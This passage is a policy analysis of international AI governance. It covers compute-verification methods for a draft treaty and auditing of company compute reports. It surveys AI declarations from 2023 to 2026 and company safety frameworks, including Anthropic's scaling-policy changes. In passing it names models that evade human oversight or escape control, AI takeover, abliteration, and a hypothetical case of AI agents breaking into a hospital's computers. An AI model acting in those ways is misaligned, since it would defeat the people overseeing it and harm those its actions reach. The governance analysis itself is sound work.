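| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
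|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Officials would thus find most clusters at about the time those clusters could first be used to break the limit. But this schedule allows two years for the smallest clusters, while the treaty text gives states only 120 days to register everything.

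Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are doing. Under current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does, so slow cables can keep a cluster from training large models. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a more flexible method that doesn't require either side to trust the other's chips. Devices on the network record what the servers send and receive, and a separate secure facility reruns samples of the declared work to see whether the results match.

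These tools are not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a post by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. With better tools, governments could turn them back on.

### Reporting what the compute is for

A less drastic treaty would leave the data centres running and ask companies to report what their chips are doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every plan for pacing AI needs such reports. Even a rule that only requires safeguards needs them, because a company could switch the safeguards off on computers that nobody was watching. Auditors therefore have to check that the visible chips are doing what the company reports, and that the company has no hidden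 ones.

In the accounts Dean and Larsen describe, the company logs every job on its chips. For a research job, it records who owns the job, which code and data the job uses, and which AI agents the job has started. For customer work, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit and, with help from AI, sorts the jobs by purpose. It might publish totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

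Dean and Larsen illustrate this with an imaginary company before and after pacing:

| Use of compute | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first row includes customer work that the company then trains on. Research that improves both safety and capability also belongs there, or a company could get around a cap by renaming its projects.

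Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" row, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a company had mislabelled a tenth of the compute in that row, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one false entry. If it had mislabelled only a fiftieth, the chance would be 45 percent, but repeating the sample every two weeks would soon turn up a false entry if the company kept mislabelling. The method depends on someone recognising a false entry when they see it, and it cannot reveal jobs that the company never logged.

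### What the 6 percent estimate depends on

Dean and Larsen's error estimate of about 6 percent already assumes extra safeguards against cheating. It is based on a judgment of how well those safeguards would work, not on a trial audit.

The 6 percent figure depends on the auditors knowing about all the company's chips, including any it rents or uses through another firm. They must also be able to tell capability research from other work and convert different kinds of chips into one unit fairly. Dean and Larsen worry most about outside compute and mislabelled research, partly because both can happen without anyone deliberately lying. They also mention deceptive executives and conspiracies that the leadership knows nothing about. A government that wanted to cheat could put pressure on the auditors too, so the figure is more doubtful for a treaty than for a domestic law.

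The effect of the error also depends on what it is a percentage of. Suppose a company is allowed to use 15 percent of its compute for capability research. If the error is 6 percent of that amount, the true figure could be 15.9 percent, which hardly matters. If it is 6 percent of all the company's compute, the true figure could be 21 percent, which is 40 percent over the limit.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They expect this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty. They published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

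The main alternative to a cap is a deployment lag, like SB 27's waiting period for new models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider caps about as good as lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect later. Both policies require an account of what the chips are being used for.

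Researchers also disagree about where the compute for safety research should come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that can take that compute from customers or from capability research. In one version, taking it from customers early on cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Cutting capability research as well improved the result by no more than one percentage point. On those figures, Dean and Larsen's plan to give customers much more compute looks like a mistake. But Gan's model limits how long a regulator may delay new capabilities, so its results have little bearing on the long delays that MIRI wants.

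### From a declared run to an audit

An imaginary company with 100,000 H100s is subject to a conditional treaty that requires notice of training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. It declares that it will train a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using 40,000 of its chips for 29 days. Inspectors check the chips against the register and calculate that the declared time and compute agree.

Halfway through training, evaluators test the model on the water company's network from the earlier example, which has 20 planted weaknesses. The model finds 13, which is above the capability threshold of 10. The treaty forbids training a model further once it is above the threshold until inspectors approve new safeguards, so the developer stops and the inspectors lock up the half-trained weights.

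The company now has 40,000 free chips. It reports that 10,000 have gone to safety research and 30,000 to serving customers, which doubles the number serving customers to 60,000. If this is true, the company should be doing about twice as much work for customers as before. Billing records show an increase of only 50%, which would account for 15,000 of the extra chips and leave the other 15,000 unexplained.

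In two weeks, 15,000 chips could perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a third of what remained of the training run. The cause may be innocent, such as customers asking harder questions that take longer to answer. The auditors ask for the logs and rerun a sample of the jobs to check.

If the auditors could miss 6 percent of the company's compute, the company could hide 6,000 chips and use them to finish the second half of the run in about 14 weeks. An error that is tolerable under a cap could therefore let the company get around an order to stop. Locking up the weights helps, because the company would have to start the run again, which would take about 28 weeks.

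The steps depend on one another. The auditors use the declaration to work out how many chips should have become free, and the evaluation gives the inspectors a reason to stop the run. Without the audit, the company could carry on training under another name.

### Hidden sites and scattered chips

Building a secret data centre is the most obvious way to cheat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If smugglers had brought in a million and inspectors found 99 percent of them, the remaining 10,000 could still perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. The operators would have to keep builders, technicians and researchers quiet during that time, which is why the draft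 relies so heavily on whistleblowers.

A cheat could also spread the chips across many sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster, but ordinary internet connections would make them less efficient. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have to notice it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that one inspection could expose the whole network, because each site has to communicate with the rest. It says a cheat could disguise the traffic, but that the operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret.

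Cheating is easier to detect when the cheater rents its chips. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, examines how developers could split up or modify their work to avoid regulation, and derives a way for cloud companies to detect this. A government that owned all the chips it used would have no cloud company monitoring it.

### Public models and absent states

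No treaty can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the MIRI draft limits further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP. But 16 H100s, the largest cluster anyone could keep without registering it, could do that much training in about 73 days. Post-training can achieve a lot with little compute, so this is one of the draft's weaker limits. It also does not apply to better prompts or tools.

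States outside the treaty would find it hard to build anything larger, because members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so a coalition would have that long to persuade or pressure the others.

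The threat of military action is less convincing against some states than others. A small country might give in, but bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war the treaty is supposed to help prevent. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) suggests that the United States threaten to restrict trade to bring China to an agreement. This is less dangerous, but China could restrict trade in return.

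### When a party disputes a finding

Suppose the company with 15,000 unexplained chips is Chinese and American officials do not believe its explanation. Under the MIRI draft, China would have 36 hours to acknowledge a US complaint and five days to answer it. If the Americans were still dissatisfied, they could ask the council for a challenge inspection.

The council initially has only two members and acts by consensus, so China could veto the inspection, and apparently also a finding that it had broken the treaty. The United States could do the same if China accused an American company. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar weakness.

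The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries keep their own intelligence operations and giving them everything the technical body learns. It also lets a state take protective action on "credible evidence" and has the council review it afterwards. A dispute could therefore move quickly from an unanswered question to sabotage or an air strike before any neutral body has decided who is right.

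*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that cheating becomes safe if inspectors accept every anomaly as a technical fault, but the agreement soon collapses if they treat every fault as cheating. It recommends testing the equipment for false alarms beforehand and agreeing on a series of increasingly detailed investigations to determine whether an anomaly was due to error or malice. For the unexplained chips, inspectors might check the full logs, then rerun selected jobs, then visit the site with access to staff. For this to work between rivals, each investigation would have to begin automatically, because the accused state could block a vote.

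### Whether such treaties are attainable

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They would begin with joint declarations and information sharing, and add limits later. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with American regulation, which would also slow China somewhat because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

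AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors who could question staff and examine hardware would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. It says only political will is missing, and that this could appear quickly if AI caused mass unemployment or spread dangerous weapons. There is already some public support for a slowdown. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, though the poll did not ask whether they would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

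In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that supporters of pacing have not settled what it means, so opponents attack plans nobody supports and supporters promise benefits that may never come. Leicht still expects governments to try pacing, and wants workable rules ready before they do.

The choice of limit affects who would sign. Salib argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A cap on each company's research share could have that effect, because a country with five times as many chips could still do five times as much research. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is the same for everyone, so it should be more acceptable to China and less acceptable to the United States, which would give up its lead.

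### Who would hold the power

A treaty that lets governments track chips, approve training runs and interview researchers gives them powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They would limit the risk of abuse by defining the new powers narrowly and making governments share control of them.

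This reply is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence may come fairly soon. Someone who expects it to take fifty years would be accepting surveillance of researchers now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

The reply also barely addresses power between states. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China can amend the treaty alone, while other members can only make recommendations. Brazil, for instance, would have to register its chips and admit inspectors under rules that two other countries could change without its consent. The council can admit more members only if both original members agree. The conditional treaty's network of safety institutes would probably spread authority more widely, but it might take longer to order a company to stop.

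## What the declarations of 2023 to 2026 say and leave out

The treaties with numerical limits exist only as drafts. The texts governments have agreed on are shorter and looser, and none contains a compute threshold.

| Text | Compute threshold | Evaluation duty | Red line | Verification | Deadline | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | None | General responsibility of developers | None | None | Another summit in 2024 | 28 countries and the EU |
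| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | None | None | None | None | None | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | None | None | None, but severe risks named | None | Threshold proposals before the next summit | 27 countries and the EU |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | None | States assess risks | States must consider bans | States report on themselves | First report within two years of joining | European and other states, and the EU |
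| Paris statement, February 2025 | None | None | None | None | None | 58 countries |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None | None | None | None | None | More than 80 delegations attended |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | None | Requested of companies | None | A possible future institution | None | 20 countries and the European Commission |
| US-Chinese summit, September 2026 | None | None | None | None | Next talks by November | United States and China |
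| US-Chinese meeting, November 2026 | None | None | No major military action without a human | None | None | United States and China |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | None | Optional for developers | None | Named as urgent, no method | None | 9 countries and 9 companies |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories included the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models and gave developers a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them. It did not specify who would do the testing or what result would be unacceptable.

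Governments came closest to common thresholds in Seoul six months later. The leaders' text, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), dealt mostly with cooperation. Its annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), dealt mostly with cooperation on testing research. But on the second day, ministers from a larger group of countries signed a separate statement that named specific abilities. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it helped people obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. They also agreed to work on shared thresholds for such risks and to have proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France.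 China did not sign the ministers' statement.

The French summit took place nine months later, and its final statement contained no thresholds. In the text CNW (2025) distributed, the signatories commend the earlier summits but only "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The Prime Minister of Canada published a list of 58 signatory countries, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

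By the time governments met in New Delhi in February 2026, the dangers of AI had become one subject among many. *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"), a newsletter from the French AI safety group CeSIA, describes a final declaration in seven "chakras", or pillars, one of which was about making AI resources more widely available. The summits' names also moved away from safety, from Britain's AI Safety Summit to France's AI Action Summit and India's AI Impact Summit.

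It is reasonable for governments to discuss access to AI, particularly those without a frontier developer in their country. But each new subject took space in a short text that ministers had to approve within a few days, and the work on thresholds had no other forum with a deadline.

### A binding treaty in general terms

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It binds the states that ratify it. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign.

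The terms of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI are about as general as those of the Vienna Convention on ozone. Each party must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with those values. A government that briefly considered a ban and decided against it would have met this second requirement.

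The exclusions matter even more for frontier models. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. It is therefore unclear whether the convention would apply to a company that trained a very dangerous model and kept it in-house. Each state can also choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or address the risks in some other way.

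States must report to a conference of all the parties on what they have done, first within two years of joining and then periodically. That is more follow-up than any of the summit declarations provide. The conference could in time press governments to explain weak reports, but it has no inspectors and no agreed limit to judge them against.

### The call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published a much more pointed text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Journalists who reported 21 countries probably counted Finland twice, because its president and prime minister both signed. France did not sign, according to *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* (Le Monde Informatique), although other leaders may still add their names.

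The leaders asked companies for safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for the evaluators to do their job. This is the strongest wording on testing in any of the ten texts, but a company can later drop a test that it imposes on itself. Most of the signatories lead governments that could require testing by law, and they did not promise to do so.

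They also asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is the only one of the ten texts that describes a capability threshold as a trigger. It doesn't specify which capabilities count, where the threshold lies or how to test for it, and the consequence of crossing it would be a meeting. A meeting would still help, because governments that learn of a dangerous model early have more time to respond. But somebody has to call it, and a state that wanted to avoid it could argue that no threshold had been crossed.

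### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended a few days later. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to open a communication channel for incidents. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). At talks before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

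The missing definition could soon matter. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. Officials in Washington might see a mistake for the company to sort out with the hospital, while officials in Beijing might see an attack. The channel would be most useful in such a case, but neither side would be obliged to use it.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, but none of these measures limits what either country may build.

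Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a television interviewer that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in three ways:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
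- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions";
- no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

These versions would forbid different things. If a commander launches a swarm of drones that then choose their own targets, a human has started the operation but has not been involved in every decision. The first version would forbid this and the third would allow it. The two sides would have had to choose between the versions if they had written a text.

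The understanding is broader than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is probably also harder to keep, because in a battle between drones, the side that waits for human approval may lose. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the two countries' competition over AI. That helps explain why they could reach it, but it also means the agreement doesn't slow the competition.

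### The Paris Call, clause by clause

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought around 50 leaders, executives and researchers together in Paris and by video. The Élysée published the resulting document as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the Prime Minister of Canada as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government as the Paris Declaration.

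Reports of who signed it differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists six countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The text from the Government of the Netherlands adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine. Both lists include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc also lists Sakana AI, which the Dutch list omits. The Dutch list is more authoritative because it comes from a signatory. The United States is on neither list, although Bessent joined the discussion. China, Google and Meta are also absent from both.

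The signatories name their fears plainly. They want to reduce dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as risks from models that act more independently or escape human control. They also mention abliteration, a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which anyone can use on a model whose weights are public. What they promise to do about these dangers varies a lot:

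| Subject | What the signatories undertake | Could an outsider recognise a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers will have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training | Yes, with access for a drill |
| Outside evaluation | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Hardly ever |
| Disclosure | Developers will disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Only if hidden information came out |
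| Safety standards | All will ensure strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Where such standards exist |
| Evaluation findings | All will publish the non-sensitive ones in a standard format | In part, once there is a format |
| Incidents | All recognise the value of sharing alerts, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help | No |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels | Yes |

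The companies' most definite promise is that they will be able to shut models down. It covers models in training and in internal use, which many rules omit. An inspector could ask a company to stop a running model and time how long it took. But the text requires only the ability and doesn't specify when a developer must use it, so a company could watch a model do something alarming, leave it running and still have kept the promise. The promise is also limited to models "within their control", which leaves out copies that somebody has stolen or downloaded.

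The clause on outside evaluation gives developers two ways to avoid it. They support evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate, and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Existing arrangements were fairly demanding for Anthropic, which had already given METR's staff access to its internal tools, but a company that had never allowed outside testing could argue that refusing it was consistent with existing practice.

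In September, the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway called for mandatory testing. Seven weeks later, they signed this weaker wording. The two positions are compatible, because a government can sign the Paris Call and still pass a law that requires testing. But companies signed only the November text, so the difference in wording probably reflects what they would accept.

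The promise on safety standards looks stronger because it mentions "strict compliance", official oversight and independent evaluation, but its effect depends on where a company operates. It adds little in the EU, where companies must already obey the AI Act, and has no effect in a country with no standards for frontier models. It has most effect where an authority has issued or endorsed voluntary standards, because a signatory has now undertaken to follow them. Governments that signed could therefore make the Paris Call more demanding by recognising a good standard, without renegotiating the text.

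The signatories also declare "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results" in several areas, including verification, but set no deadlines. A government that had not opened its whistleblower channel by 2030 could therefore say it was still working on it.

### CeSIA's criticism and the French defence

The most prominent criticism came from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which describes itself as an independent nonprofit that works to prevent major AI risks and which helped to organise the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (CeSIA, 2025). Stanciuc reports CeSIA's verdict that the Paris Call lacks force, and points out that the signatories agreed on no shared limits to risk.

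The text of the Paris Call supports CeSIA's complaint, though a group that campaigns for red lines would be expected to dislike a declaration without any. The Paris Call contains no capability threshold, no prohibition and no consequence for breaking a promise. CeSIA had made much the same complaint about the New Delhi text, where it fits better because that text had nothing like the Paris Call's promises on shutdown and whistleblowers.

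Macron presented the result as a success. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reports him as saying that the participants backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. This summary covers the subjects fairly but makes the commitments sound firmer than they are. Independent assessment is optional for developers, and the signatories mainly agreed that sharing alerts is valuable.

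France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, makes a better case in an article in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), though he was writing before the Paris meeting and about the UN. He describes an international effort at regulation that will take time but is irreversible. On that view, it is too early to judge the Paris Call by the standards of a finished treaty. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and they named an existing network of testing institutes that could help make results comparable. The Vienna Convention was a plausible first step because there was a place to work out exact terms and a reason to expect them soon. The network gives the Paris signatories such a place, but they still lack a reason to expect exact terms soon.

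### Missing in different ways

An agreement can leave out a term to different degrees, and the imaginary model Larch shows how much the degree matters. Even with its safeguards on, Larch tripled the share of untrained people who could complete a task that stands in for one step in making a biological weapon.

- **Absent.** Under the Paris statement of 2025, nobody has to test Larch, so nobody may ever learn this.
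- **Promised for later.** The Seoul ministers named help with biological weapons as a severe risk. They would have had to agree on a threshold before they could apply one to Larch.
- **Named but undefined.** Under the September call, outside testers measure the tripling. Some governments think that it crosses a capability threshold and want to meet, and the government of the country where Larch was made disagrees.
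- **Optional.** Under the Paris Call, the company may decide that its own tests are enough and that outside evaluation would be disproportionate.
- **Left to national authorities.** If the company is in the EU, it must assess and reduce the risk under the AI Act. In a country without such a law, it can release Larch the same afternoon.

Some of these gaps would be much easier to close than others. Governments could complete the September call's threshold by adding an annex with a test and a number, as the parties to the chemical convention did with their lists. An optional clause is harder to change, because somebody probably insisted on making it optional.

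### Why drafters leave the terms out

Governments explain why they signed or stayed out more often than why they chose a particular phrase, so some of this is inference. The clearest public statements come from the United States. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. After the summit with Xi in September 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan adds that the United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

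Any drafter who wants an American signature therefore has good reason to leave out limits. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the United States signed neither of the Paris texts nor the September call, and all three still lack limits. France may have hoped until late that the United States would join, since Bessent took part in the November meeting. But the governments that did sign could have gone further among themselves once it was clear that the Americans would not sign.

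Britain refused to sign in 2025 for nearly the opposite reason. A spokesman said the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. The vague wording therefore did not win over the United States, and it was one of Britain's stated reasons for not signing. Some observers may doubt that this was Britain's real motive, since signing without its closest ally would have been awkward. Britain did sign the Paris Call in 2026, although the United States again did not and that text is hardly precise either.

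Many governments also want these negotiations to address access to AI. The leaders who signed the September call said that stronger oversight must not make access to AI's benefits more unequal. A country with no frontier developer has little to restrain at home, and its diplomats may prefer to focus on access to models, computing power and training. They may also suspect that limits would make the advantage of those now ahead in AI permanent.

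The UN's own negotiators seem to have lowered their expectations too. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, led the talks on safe AI at a UN meeting in July 2026. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, writes with Bogantes Zamora that companies should release new systems only after independent tests "against agreed thresholds of what they can do". Their article then turns to what the UN could do immediately, given the constraints it works under. They recommend:

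- a formal channel between the UN's scientists and its negotiators;
- a common safety baseline drawn from existing texts;
- a fund to help poorer countries take part;
- joint regulatory trials by small groups of countries.

The list does not include agreeing on the thresholds. The common baseline would also have the same gaps as the texts it came from. One suggested source is the promises companies made in Seoul, which let each company choose its own thresholds.

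Thresholds and evaluations are also hard to agree on in time for a summit. The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and evaluators disagree about what their tests measure. A declaration usually has to be ready on a date that the host chose months earlier, and diplomats would probably not agree on the right number of FLOP by then.

### Where the UN stands

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council met to discuss AI at the request of France, which held the presidency that month. It heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Barrot writes that he called the meeting because of serious incidents with the companies' models that summer, and that it would be naive to think governments know about all the incidents. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them.

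The slower UN process is open to every country. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with 170 countries present, and the panel presented its first assessment there. The next session is in May 2027. The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so it could report how much a model helps novices but would find it hard to recommend where to set a threshold. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, which excludes much of what worries the United States and China about each other.

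On 23 November, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to put safeguards in place within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) adds that he wants a global framework with independent oversight. He can't make governments negotiate such a framework.

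China has since said that it backs a global framework for AI safety, according to Euronews' *China says it backs global framework for AI safety* (2026). This commits China to little while nobody has proposed what the framework would contain. Whether China accepts outside evaluation of Chinese models will show how serious its support is. The American position is the larger obstacle, because Kratsios has rejected global governance however the rules are worded.

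The General Assembly could adopt a framework without American support, since no country has a veto there, but its resolutions are generally not binding. Smaller groups may act first. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, but the United States, which is hosting, has asked the G20 to leave AI alone. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). If the Global Dialogue took up thresholds at its session in May, its members would have about six months to agree on them before Guterres's year ended.

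## What has happened where common limits were missing

Because the declarations set no common limits, companies chose their own, and national authorities dealt with accidents under their existing laws. By December 2026, there was enough experience of both to ask what a more definite agreement would have changed.

### Thresholds that each company sets for itself

The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The last promise is a kind of red line, but each company sets its own threshold.

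In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released frameworks just in time, and xAI released a draft. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. That figure includes revisions, so it doesn't show exactly how many of the original 16 kept the promise.

AI companies' limits differ a lot. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the highest threshold is roughly a fivefold speed-up that lasts for several months, or an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for AI research. A company that tripled its pace of research could therefore exceed Anthropic's threshold without reaching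 OpenAI's highest one or triggering any in Meta's framework. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Companies can also move their limits. Anthropic keeps the most detailed public record of its changes, with nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes loosened a standard as the company got close to it. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. In May 2025, it narrowed the list of insiders that its next security level had to stop, according to Anthropic (2026), and it activated that level the same month. Other changes made the policy stricter. Since April 2026, for example, a trust that helps choose Anthropic's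 board has had to approve the company's outside reviewers.

A company that learns more about its models has good reasons to revise its rules. But when a company writes the rules it has to meet, outsiders can hardly tell whether it changed them to correct a mistake or to make them easier to meet.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to stop training any model that crossed certain thresholds unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

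The policy's main argument is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.
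- Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had shifted towards competitiveness.
- Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company. RAND, an American research organisation, had found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

Anthropic's argument about competitors is essentially the case for common limits, made by a company that gains commercially from not being bound. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but Anthropic gave up its pledge before any competitor had taken advantage of it, and conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

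Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. A commenter on that post replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Both can be right, since the text contained an escape clause but people had still relied on what they heard about it.

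It is also unclear whether the new policy is compatible with what Anthropic promised in Seoul. Anthropic can still refuse to release a model whose risks it considers intolerable, and in April it added a sentence clarifying that it is still free to pause. But it no longer promises to pause, and nobody has the authority to decide whether that is enough.

A definite agreement would probably have mattered here, because some of the policy's promises depend on competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it says it will match their precautions and delay its own models until it has done so. It also says it will delay them if it is clearly in the lead. A common limit with inspections could supply the evidence the first promise requires. These are only stated intentions, but few companies have put such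 promises in writing.

### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

Nine months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic meets this threshold if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation rather than more staff or chips.

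A footnote illustrates the doubling with a hypothetical normal year in which developers use three times as much compute and get three times as much from each operation, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still grew only threefold, the gain per operation would have to be 27-fold, equal to three normal years of such gains.

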